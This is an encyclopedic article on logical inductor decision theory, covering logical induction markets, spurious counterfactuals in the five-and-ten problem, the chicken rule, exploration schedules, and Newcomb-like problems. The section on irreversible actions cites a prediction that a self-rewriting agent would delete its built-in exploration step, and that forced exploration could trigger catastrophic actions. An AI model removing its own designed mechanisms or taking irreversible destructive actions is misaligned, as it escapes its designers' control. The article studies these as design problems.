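# Logical inductor decision theory and its spurious-counterfactual problems

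## Logical inductors and the agents built on them

Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) is a family of designs for an idealised decision-making program. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began discussing it in 2016. An LIDT agent takes its beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a given program will output. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility under those beliefs. The designs are meant for studying whether good beliefs about mathematics are enough for good decisions when the agent is itself a mathematical object. They are not meant for practical use, because a logical inductor is far too slow.

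### Why a program has trouble asking "what if?"

Decision theory compares what would happen under each available action. This causes a problem when the agent is a known, deterministic program, because such a program has exactly one output for a given input. If the program outputs 10, then "the program outputs 5" is a false statement of arithmetic, and in classical logic a false statement implies anything. Outputting 5 would therefore imply a utility of zero and also a utility of a million.

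Probability theory seems to offer a way round this problem because it can condition on an event without asserting it, but ordinary probability assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical fact. If A implies B, the reasoner must give B at least the probability of A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2 without computing anything. The same law applies to the agent's own output, so the true action gets probability 1 and every other action gets 0. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so the conditional expectation for any other action is zero divided by zero.

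*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) meets this problem when it tries to define an agent that evaluates each policy by conditioning on the statement that its own program outputs that policy. For every policy but one, the statement has probability zero. Oesterheld (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, goes further and holds that logical omniscience leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent. Such environments are common in game theory, because each player faces others who predict that player's move.

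LIDT relies on the hope that an agent with limited time, which has not finished working out its own output, can give each action positive probability, so that every conditional expectation is defined. Mathematicians reason in a similar way about unproved statements. If asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, they would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves, a sensible answer about a case later proved impossible.

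### The logical induction criterion

Making the hope precise requires an account of reasonable uncertainty about logic. Garrabrant and colleagues base theirs on a stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the market sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ, which serves as the sentence's probability. For example, P_n(φ) = 0.75 means that on day n the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75% and is willing to buy or sell shares in φ at 75 cents.

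A deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes a growing, always finite list of settled sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. This process is slow, and the point of the theory is to get the price of a sentence right before the process settles it.

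The market has to withstand traders, which are programs that produce, for each day n, a rule turning the history of prices (including that day's) into orders to buy and sell. A trader must produce the rule in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because a sentence can refer to its own price. Take a sentence that is true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents. At any price below 50 cents, a share is worth a dollar and a trader should buy; at 50 cents or above, it is worthless and the trader should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would clear the market. A continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must place no order at some price in between, and the market can post that price.

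Traders don't need to understand the sentences they trade. If a share of φ costs 40 cents and a share of its double negation costs 45, a trader can buy the first and sell the second to earn 5 cents, whatever φ is about.

A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The possible values on a given day are those under each assignment of truth values that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 20. Through day 19, the trader's worst possible loss is $9.50. From day 20, each share is worth a dollar, so the value of the trader's holdings grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits, and this condition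 is called the logical induction criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market of this kind exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm lists all the traders, holds each one to a budget, and combines their orders into a single strategy that gives less weight to traders further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined strategy can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the strategy's total gain stays below a dollar. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem because the strategy is continuous in the prices. The traders can be listed in any order, so there are many logical inductors, and they can disagree about anything the criterion does not determine. This freedom causes more trouble in a theory of action than in a theory of belief.

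### What the criterion guarantees

Nearly all the useful properties of logical inductors are proved by showing that, if prices lacked the property, some trader could make unlimited profits. Prices converge, for example, because otherwise a trader could keep buying φ at low prices and selling it at high ones. Prices also reflect patterns before they are proved. Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., however long their proofs are. Then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, so for large n the inductor assigns the nth theorem a probability near 1 by day n, even if the deductive process takes far longer to reach it. Where no efficient method can find a pattern, the price settles at the observed frequency. For example, the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7 is priced at about 10% until the digit is computed.

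An agent that reasons about itself also needs beliefs about its own beliefs. Given a sequence of sentences of the form "today's price of φ_n lies between a and b", the inductor learns to price the true ones near 1 and the false ones near 0, except where the price of φ_n is very close to a or b. It also assigns sensible prices to paradoxical sentences. If each sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8, the prices converge to 0.8, and they come so close that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

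All of these results concern limits and infinite sequences, so knowing that P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 doesn't tell us by which day the price will be accurate. "Logical Induction" proves that no computable bound on the waiting time exists for single theorems, since a program could use such a bound to decide which sentences have proofs. It also shows that a logical inductor remains one if every price on the 23rd day is set to zero, so the guarantees would not protect an agent that consulted it only on that day.

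LIDT therefore concerns an infinite sequence of decision problems rather than a single decision. Usually the sequence is one problem repeated with a rising index n. The agent in problem n acts on the beliefs P_n, and the results describe what happens as n grows.

### Conditional contracts

An agent also needs expected values. Suppose a computation defines a quantity U between 0 and 1. The expectation of U on day n is the average price of the n sentences "U > 0", "U > 1/n", "U > 2/n", ..., "U > (n−1)/n". With n = 4 and prices of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expectation is 2.4/4, or 0.6. A conditional expectation averages conditional probabilities instead, where the probability of φ given ψ is P_n(φ and ψ) divided by P_n(ψ).

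In market terms, the conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of a conditional contract, a bet on φ that is cancelled if ψ turns out false. Sam Eisenstat observed, in the discussion below Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), that traders can assemble such contracts from ordinary bets. Suppose ψ costs 40 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 10 cents, so that the conditional probability is 0.25. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 10 cents and sells a quarter of a share of ψ, also for 10 cents. Together, these trades cost nothing up front and are equivalent to a bet on φ at 25 cents that applies only if ψ is true. If ψ is false, both shares are worthless and the trader owes nothing. If ψ and φ are both true, the trader collects a dollar and pays out 25 cents. If ψ is true and φ is false, the trader loses 25 cents.

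This works well as long as ψ comes true often enough. When its probability goes to zero, the market loses its grip on the conditional. Let ψ cost a tenth of a cent. The price of "φ and ψ" should then lie somewhere between nothing and a tenth of a cent, yet across that tiny range the conditional probability runs all the way from 0 to 1. Nor does experience correct it. If ψ keeps turning out false, a trader who props up an absurd conditional price never pays for it, and a trader who knows better never earns anything by saying so. (At a price of exactly zero the ratio has no value, and Garrabrant and colleagues set it to 1 for convenience in their proofs.)

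A strong general theorem shows that a logical inductor's prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added. But if ψ contradicts the axioms, the enlarged system is inconsistent, and the theorem gives no useful protection. *Logical Induction* offers some reason for optimism, though only as an intuition. Until the deductive process refutes ψ, the inductor must hold beliefs that leave room for it, and if the refutation takes a long time, those beliefs are likely to be sensible. The paper says that conditional probabilities on statements the axioms refute are "not guaranteed to be reasonable", and these statements include the claim that an agent takes an action it does not take.

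### The plain agent

Write A_n for the agent's action in problem n and U_n for the utility of that problem. The plain agent computes the prices P_n, works out the expectation of U_n given A_n = a for every available action a, and outputs the action with the highest figure. Garrabrant defines it for two actions, labelled 5 and 10:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

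Here E_n is the expectation under P_n. The definition refers to itself but is not circular, because the sentence "A_n = 5" contains a description of the agent's program, and the market can assign the sentence a probability without running that program.

Suppose the two expectations are 0.4 for action 5 and 0.7 for action 10, so the agent takes action 10. The deductive process later establishes both the action and the utility. If the utility was 0.6, traders who bet on 0.7 lose money, and the estimate for action 10 improves in later problems. The contracts conditional on action 5 are void, so the estimate of 0.4 carries over to the next problem untested.

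The problem gets worse as the inductor learns to predict its own prices P_n, because the action A_n is a simple function of them. If the two expectations stay clearly different from one problem to the next, the probability of the action with the lower expectation approaches zero. LIDT relies on uncertainty about the agent's own output to keep every action possible, and the inductor loses that uncertainty as it gets better at predicting itself. This can produce spurious counterfactuals, which are false beliefs about an action that persist because they keep the agent from taking it. Most versions of LIDT respond with epsilon exploration, which makes the agent occasionally try every action.

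Philosophers would class the plain agent as evidential. Evidential decision theory ranks an action by the expected utility given that one takes it, while causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung disease, and smoking itself were harmless, a simple evidential reasoner would abstain because smoking is evidence of having the gene. A causal reasoner would see no reason to abstain. LIDT has a version of each, LIEDT and LICDT, which differ in how they use exploration.

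### Origins

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published *Logical Induction* in 2016. The paper is about belief, and its only suggestion about decisions is that understanding impossible suppositions better could lead to better decision algorithms. After its publication, Garrabrant turned to decision theory, hoping to use inductors to build a logical form of updateless decision theory. In that theory, proposed by Wei Dai, an agent chooses a policy using the beliefs it held before its observations.

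Much of the work that followed appeared as short posts on the Agent Foundations forum, MIRI's venue for technical notes. Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* lists many of them. One proposes training inductors to predict an action's effects from what happened to similar, "logically previous" agents that took it. Another is described in its title as a failed attempt at updatelessness.

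No founding paper introduced LIEDT and LICDT. People at MIRI began discussing them soon after the logical inductor was developed, mainly as baselines for better designs to beat, and it is unclear who first proposed them. LIEDT was the obvious first thing to try, and Garrabrant thought that LICDT, a small modification, might have been Taylor's idea. Abram Demski worked out many of the variants and their failures in posts during 2017. The formal definition given above for the plain agent comes from Garrabrant's April 2017 post, which uses it to show how badly such an agent can go wrong.

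## The five-and-ten problem and beliefs about actions never taken

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. Nothing is hidden, and nothing else depends on the choice. Even so, an agent that relies on proofs or on a logical inductor can take the five-dollar bill.

### A proof that makes itself true

The proof-based version of the problem is older. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, follows a model by Vladimir Slepnev and studies an agent that knows its own program and its environment's program. For each action, the agent looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the action leads to some particular utility. It then takes the action with the highest proven utility. The agent has a halting oracle, an idealised device that determines whether any given statement has a proof, so the search always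 ends.

The agent gets a utility of 5 for taking the 5 and 10 for taking the 10, and both facts are easy to prove from the environment's program. But if the agent takes the 5, then "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 0" is also true, because its condition is false.

Suppose the agent tests possible utilities in a fixed order and stops at the first one with a proof. For the 5 it tries a utility of 5 first, and for the 10 it tries 0 first. An argument about this agent can then run as follows:

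1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the 5.
2. Then there is a proof that it does not take the 10, and therefore a proof that taking the 10 leads to a utility of 0.
3. The agent tries 0 first, so it finds that proof and records 0 for the 10. It records 5 for the 5.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.

Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so it proves that if there is a proof that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. Arithmetic therefore proves that the agent takes the 5. The proof supposed in step 1 exists, and the agent does take the 5. Every step is valid, and the conditional about the 10 is true as a statement of logic, but it gives the wrong answer to the question the agent needed to ask, which was how much the 10 would have paid.

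Step 3 of the argument fails unless the agent knows its own search order. Benson-Tilsen proves that a search order guarantees the best action for all payoffs if and only if it tries the highest possible utility first for every action. With such an order, a proof that the agent avoids some action would make that action look as good as possible instead of worthless. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the same idea in an agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one.

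The protection covers only an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply their procedure to a different program, which always outputs "Low", and ask which output would be best for it: High (worth 3), Med (worth 2) or Low (worth 1). If the procedure considers Med before High, it picks Med, because the program provably never outputs Med and so there is a proof that outputting Med leads to 3.

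Looking for short proofs first doesn't help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an environment that runs a long computation before paying out the larger sum. This lengthens the non-spurious proof that the better action is better. The spurious proof doesn't need to cover the computation, so it stays about as short.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a more direct repair, the chicken rule. Before comparing utilities, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. If arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make the proof's conclusion false. So the rule is never triggered, and the agent never gets a worthless conditional from a proof that it avoids an action. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because it seems to deliberately sabotage the agent's self-knowledge.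 The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. If the agent must take any action to which it assigns probability zero, its beliefs may settle on an infinitesimal probability instead.

### The wealthy trader

An inductor can go wrong without proving anything. Garrabrant gives the plain agent the utility U_n = A_n/10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 worth 1. Garrabrant then describes a logical inductor for which A_n tends to 5 as n grows, rather than to 10, the limit one would like to prove.

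The inductor resembles the one in "Logical Induction", except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. Each day this trader spends its money on conditional contracts, holding the expected utility given the 5 at about 0.5 and the expected utility given the 10 at about 0. No other trader can afford to move these prices much. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5. Its utility is 0.5, so the contracts on the 5 were accurately priced. The contracts on the 10 are void. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same in the next problem. (Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process settles A_n and U_n before the next day. If it takes longer, the trader can use the trick on a sparser sequence of problems.)

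This does not violate the logical induction criterion, because no trader can profit from the false price. A better-informed trader that buys contracts on the 10 for a cent only gets the cent back, so it never earns the wealth it would need to correct the price.

The criterion does make the inductor learn that taking the 10 gives a utility of 1, but only in a form that doesn't help the agent. The inductor's probability for the sentence "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" tends to 1. Now suppose the inductor thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent takes the 10, and a 99% chance that the utility is 0 if it does. The sentence still has a probability of about 0.999999, but the expected utility given that the agent takes the 10 is 0.01.

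In the discussion of Garrabrant's post, Eisenstat pointed out that this particular example can be fixed by requiring the prices to obey propositional logic exactly and giving every sentence already proved a price of exactly 1. "If A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" is easy to prove, so the case where the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing must have probability 0. The expected utility if the agent takes the 10 is then 1, however unlikely it is to do so. Another commenter, cousin_it, noted that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule, and suggested that the problem lies in the inductor as an approximation to such an oracle.

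The fix works only because the payoff is provable. Eisenstat explained that an inductor is meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience. If the payoff of the 10 depends on a computation too long to finish, the agent may have no proved sentence connecting the action to the utility. The wealthy trader can then push the inductor's estimate of that payoff back to zero.

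A commenter called William_S proposed that whenever the agent faces a decision, the designer add traders rich enough to keep the probability of every action above ε. The hope was that the wealthy trader would lose its fortune betting against them. Eisenstat replied that the wealthy trader's bets are conditional, so they lose money only if the agent actually takes the 10, not if the market just assigns some probability to its doing so.

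William_S also asked whether an example with one dominant trader was a fair test. The example shows that some logical inductors fail, but an agent built on a different one might take the 10 from the start. Eisenstat defended the example by saying that inductors' behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. That seems reasonable here, since the logical induction criterion alone doesn't assure a designer that their inductor is a good one.

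Decision markets, where people bet on the results of each option and bets on rejected options are cancelled, have the same defect. In the discussion of *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), a commenter pointed out that a rich manipulator could keep a bad option ranked first because bets on the better one would never settle. The essay mainly criticised a different bias, which arises when traders expect new information before the decision. Robin Hanson, the economist who devised these markets, replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that organisers can avoid that bias, for instance by using prices conditional on random decisions.

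### Exploration

Random decisions are also the standard repair for LIDT, although a deterministic agent has to produce the randomness itself. Garrabrant's exploring agent applies these rules in order:

- If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the 5.
- If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the 10.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility.

Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the agent currently prefers the 5. If the market prices "A_n = 10" at half a cent, the agent takes the 10 and each share pays a dollar, so traders profit by buying. If the price stays at two cents, the agent keeps taking the 5 and traders profit by selling. The price therefore settles near the one-cent threshold, as it does for other paradoxical sentences about the inductor's own prices. The agent takes the 10 about 1% of the time, and the inductor cannot predict on which occasions.

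Garrabrant later presented the same trick in a short talk, *What Would I Do?*, as a general way for a program to make pseudorandom choices by predicting its own output and doing the opposite. If a program goes left whenever it gives "left" a probability below one half, the theory guarantees that the proportion of lefts keeps coming back arbitrarily close to one half. The choices are not quite like coin flips, though, because the program may go left many times in a row.

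Exploration makes the trader lose money on the false belief. Suppose the wealthy trader has a million dollars and holds the price down by selling 1,000 contracts a day on the utility of the 10, at one cent each. Whenever the agent explores, the contracts stand, the utility is 1, and the trader loses $990. It is bankrupt after about 1,010 explorations, or roughly 100,000 problems. A richer trader would last longer but still go bankrupt, because with a fixed ε the agent never stops exploring. Once the trader can no longer hold the price down, the expected utility given the 10 approaches 1, and the agent takes the 10 even when it isn't exploring.

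From then on, the agent takes the 5 only to explore. Garrabrant's formal guarantee is that the lower density of taking the 5 is at most ε. The lower density is the smallest value that the proportion of 5s among the first N problems keeps returning to as N grows, so the guarantee allows long stretches in which the agent takes the 5 more often than ε. The guarantee also requires that taking the 10 to explore pays the same as taking it deliberately. This is true here but can fail if something in the environment predicts the agent or punishes exploration.

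Garrabrant describes exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule. Both make an agent take an action because it is too sure that it won't. But a sound agent never has to act on the chicken rule, whereas exploration works only because the agent actually takes the action. After the talk, Ben Pace objected that it was a shame if an agent could have accurate beliefs only by pretending it would act on a strange edge case. Garrabrant answered that the agent wouldn't be pretending, since it would explore with probability ε, and agreed that this was "pretty awful".

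### Exploring less and less

With a fixed ε, the agent keeps exploring to get information it already has. At ε = 0.01, it takes the 5 about once in a hundred problems and loses 0.5 each time. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) develops Garrabrant's idea of avoiding this loss by letting the rate of exploration fall to zero while the total amount stays infinite.

An agent that explores with probability 2^(−n) in problem n explores too little. These probabilities add up to 1, so a rich enough trader can absorb the losses and keep the false belief going. A rate of 1/n can also be too low, even though 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, because a trader can choose when to act. If it supports the false belief only in problems 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the exploration rates in those problems are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. The agent would then do well in most problems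 but badly in those, which could be the ones that matter most.

The agent therefore has to explore infinitely often within every set of problems that an efficient trader could pick out. To arrange this, choose a probability distribution p that gives some weight to every efficiently computable infinite set X of problem numbers. In problem n, the agent explores with probability

Σ_X p(X) · X_n, where X_n = 1/k if n is the kth member of X, and X_n = 0 if n is not in X.

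Within any one set X, the exploration rates add up to at least p(X) times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite. For example, if the powers of two have a weight of 0.001, the agent explores in problem 2^20 with a probability of at least 0.001/20, or 0.00005, which is about fifty times what a rate of 1/n would give. The overall rate still tends to zero, because every X_n tends to zero and the weights add up to 1.

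A simpler formula would not work because, as a reply in the discussion of *What Would I Do?* explains, traders can exploit any rate that falls to zero and is quick to compute. They can choose days so sparse that the thresholds on them add up to a small sum, and hold the probability of the neglected action just above the threshold on each of those days. The exploration clause then never fires on those days, and the traders lose only a limited amount in total.

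The argument that the explorations really happen also had a gap. The obvious proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent explores only finitely often in some set of problems, although the market keeps pricing exploration in the kth of them at about 1/k. A trader could then collect an unlimited sum by selling shares in "the agent explores". *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) points out that this proof fails if the trader has to wait a long time to learn whether the agent explored. Until then, every share it has sold might cost it a dollar, so its possible debts grow without limit. If it waits for old bets to settle before placing new ones, it trades so rarely that its total profit stays finite.

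A later update to the post retracted most of this concern. If the delay has a bound that is reasonably easy to compute, the trader can restrict itself to a sparser set of problems whose answers arrive in time. The 2017 construction already provides infinite exploration within that set.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Reducing the rate of exploration doesn't help with an action that destroys everything of value the first time the agent takes it. The agent must never take such an action, yet the defence against wealthy traders requires it to take every action infinitely often. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges this conflict and claims good results only where actions have short-term effects. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) treats the conflict as the main argument against exploration steps, with examples such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when close to the ground.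 The post predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would delete its exploration step.

Replies to the post questioned both points. One commenter argued that an agent would keep the step if it recognised that it needed the step to judge untaken actions. Another argued that an agent learns mostly from explorations by simpler agents in similar problems, so only a few agents in the sequence need to suffer the disaster. The response was that the standard designs still explore infinitely often, and learning from others does not make them explore less often.

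Demski came to share the concern. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he observes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world, and he prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Proving that such an agent learns enough would probably require an assumption about its beliefs, for example that it knows no action is catastrophic. *Musings on Exploration* notes that LIDT in its usual form cannot represent this kind of choice, because each problem has its own separate utility. The agent has no reason to accept a loss in one problem to do better in later ones, and it cannot account for a disaster that would ruin all the later ones.

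## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and counterfactual mugging

Garrabrant's guarantee for the exploring agent can fail when the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's action, because the predictor may foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not its explorations.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and nothing if it expected two-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between dominance and expected-value maximization. Dominance favors taking both boxes, because together they always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. But if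 the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Causal decision theory usually recommends two-boxing, and evidential decision theory one-boxing.

Garrabrant builds a version from the same two actions as before:

U_n = (A_n + 100·P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000

The agent gets slightly more for taking the 10 and much more if the predictor expects it to take the 5, so taking the 5 corresponds to one-boxing. The forecast is the market's own price, so the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent.

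Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the agent takes the 5 except when it explores. The price of "A_n = 5" is then about 0.99, and taking the 5 yields (5 + 99)/1000, or 0.104. When the agent explores into the 10, it gets 0.109, because the market can't predict which rounds are explorations and the price is still 0.99. The inductor learns both figures, and the agent switches to the 10. The price of "A_n = 5" then falls to about 0.01, so the agent gets 0.011 for taking the 10 and 0.006 when it explores into the 5. Taking the 10 yields 0.005 more than taking the 5 at either price, but the switch reduces the agent's usual payoff to about a tenth of what it was.

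The agent's beliefs here are accurate, unlike those the wealthy trader imposed in the five-and-ten problem. Each conditional expectation correctly gives the payoff of an action at the current price. But the agent never learns how the price would change if it took the other action regularly. *Predictable Exploration*, a post from October 2017, makes the general point that an agent learns from exploration what happens if it takes an action unpredictably, rather than predictably. A false belief could even help the agent. If a wealthy trader held the expected utility of the 10 near zero, an agent that never explored would keep taking the 5 and get 0.105 each time.

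The result is different if the predictor can foresee explorations. With a perfect forecast in place of the market price, the 5 always yields 0.105 and the 10 always yields 0.010. The agent sees this when it explores, so it learns to take the 5.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Garrabrant considers an opponent that tries to imitate the agent and has about as much computing power.

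Suppose the opponent's cooperation is worth 0.6 to the agent and defecting adds 0.2. The opponent's probability of cooperating equals the probability it assigns to the agent cooperating. If the agent cooperates except when exploring, it gets 0.594 for cooperating and 0.794 for an unexpected defection, so it learns to defect. As the opponent gradually learns to expect this, the agent's payoff falls to about 0.206. The agent observes that the opponent now cooperates less, but treats this as independent of its own action because the opponent's move within any one round doesn't depend on whether the agent explores.

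*Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that exploration seems to mislead an agent in this way when another part of the environment behaves like the agent. That part could be a similar agent or a good enough model of the first one.

*Predictable Exploration* gives two reasons why exploring on a schedule that others can predict isn't enough to fix the problem. First, if the inductor can also predict the schedule, it can predict which action the agent will take, and its expectations for the other actions become unreliable again. Second, predictable cooperation works against an imitator but not against an opponent that chooses its own best reply. Such an opponent would defect whenever it predicted cooperation, so the agent would probably learn to defect too.

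### LIEDT and LICDT

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem, so one might expect the evidential and causal versions of LIDT to disagree as well. Demski compared them in 2017. Both use a sentence S_n that is true exactly when its own price is below ε. If S_n is true, the agent explores by taking the action it least expects to take, given that it is exploring. With k actions, it takes each one at least ε/k of the time in the long run. In the other rounds, the two agents choose as follows:

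- LIEDT takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a).
- LICDT takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n).

LICDT therefore evaluates an action only by what happens when the agent takes it while exploring. The reasoning is the same as for a randomised trial. In the smoking example, randomly assigning people to smoke or not would remove the gene's influence on who smokes.

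Both versions two-box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor shares the agent's beliefs. Demski proves this for LIEDT, using slightly different payoffs from Garrabrant's. The inductor can look up its own probability for "the agent one-boxes", so it learns to treat the predictor's contribution to the payoff as a known number. One-boxing then always looks worse by a fixed amount. If the predictor is perfect, both versions one-box.

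### XOR blackmail

LICDT does badly on XOR blackmail, a problem that philosophers use to argue for causal decision theory. A disaster may have happened, and a blackmailer can predict both the disaster and the agent's response to a letter demanding money. The blackmailer sends the letter if either the disaster has happened or the agent would pay, but not both. A simple evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying is a sign that there has been no disaster, while a causal reasoner refuses because paying cannot undo a disaster.

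In Demski's version, the disaster happens in 1% of rounds and costs 2, and the blackmailer asks for 1. LICDT compares the rounds in which it received a letter and explored. It lost 1 in the rounds where it paid, none of which had a disaster, and 2 in the rounds where it refused, all of which had one. It therefore concludes that it should pay.

An agent that always pays receives a letter in every round without a disaster and loses 1.01 per round on average, while an agent that never pays receives letters only after disasters and loses 0.02. LIEDT pays too, and both versions refuse if the blackmailer cannot predict when they will explore.

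Other kinds of learner can avoid this mistake. In the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy describes one that uses incomplete hypotheses, which predict some features of the environment and leave others open. The learner favours the hypothesis that guarantees it the best outcome. With Demski's numbers, the hypothesis that disasters happen in 1% of rounds, whatever the learner does, guarantees an average loss of no more than 0.02 if the learner refuses to pay. The hypothesis that paying prevents the disaster also fits everything the learner sees, but it doesn't predict whether a letter will arrive, so it allows a loss of 2 in every round. The learner therefore ignores this second hypothesis and refuses to pay.

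### Agents that know their own policy

Demski explains these results by saying that both versions implement ratifiability, a condition that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey added to evidential decision theory. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best after the agent takes into account that it will make that choice. Jeffrey wanted the condition to bring evidential decision theory closer to causal decision theory where the two disagreed.

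An LIDT agent knows its own policy because the inductor learns how often the agent takes each action. The agent is uncertain only about when it will explore. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent already knows that the price of "A_n = 5" is 0.01, so it learns nothing more about the prediction from its action. The evidential argument for one-boxing works only if the agent learns something about the prediction from its own choice. Similarly, someone who already knows they have a taste for smoking learns nothing more about whether they have the gene by smoking.

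A correlation remains only if the predictor can foresee explorations. The forecast then varies with the agent's exploratory actions as if they had caused it. Demski used this to propose a "law of logical causality": if learning about an event would change the agent's probability for its own action, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the action. The rule leads to one-boxing with a perfect predictor, but also to paying the blackmailer. Once a letter has arrived, the disaster is perfectly correlated with refusing, so the agent treats it as an effect of refusing.

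This also explains why LIEDT and LICDT are so similar. Once an agent has settled on one action, it takes the others only to explore, so both versions judge those actions from the same rounds. They can differ about the settled action only if its payoff is different when the agent takes it deliberately than when it explores. Demski set such problems aside as unfair, since an environment could then punish one decision theory selectively. He conjectured that the two versions can settle on the same strategies whenever the payoff depends continuously on the inductor's action probabilities and otherwise only on the action taken. His proof that they behave alike covers only a much simpler case, where the payoff depends on the action alone and no two actions have the same payoff.

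A later theorem about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions from rewards, supports the diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. It proves that an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, assuming that the agent increasingly takes the actions it values most and that its value estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p expects 10p from one-boxing and 10p + 5 from two-boxing. The best policy is to always one-box, which yields 10, but the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which yields 5.

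Ratifiability can also lead to the best policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. If Death can predict only the agent's probabilities, the best policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about whether rational choices must be ratifiable.

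### When a perfect predictor foresees exploration

LIDT agents one-box in the standard Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee when they will explore, but such a predictor can also use their exploration against them. In a comment on his comparison, Demski considered agents that, like Garrabrant's exploring agent, take a different action when they are too sure of what they will do. With ε = 0.01, such an agent never takes an action it is more than 99% sure it will take.

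In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the million-dollar box is full before it chooses. A perfect predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full, so the agent one-boxes every time it sees a full box. If this happened infinitely often, the inductor's probability that the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box would approach 1. But once that probability passed 99%, the agent would explore by two-boxing if it saw a full box, so the predictor would leave the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only finitely many times. After that, the predictor leaves the box empty in every round because the agent would still explore, and the agent never sees another full box that could change its probability.

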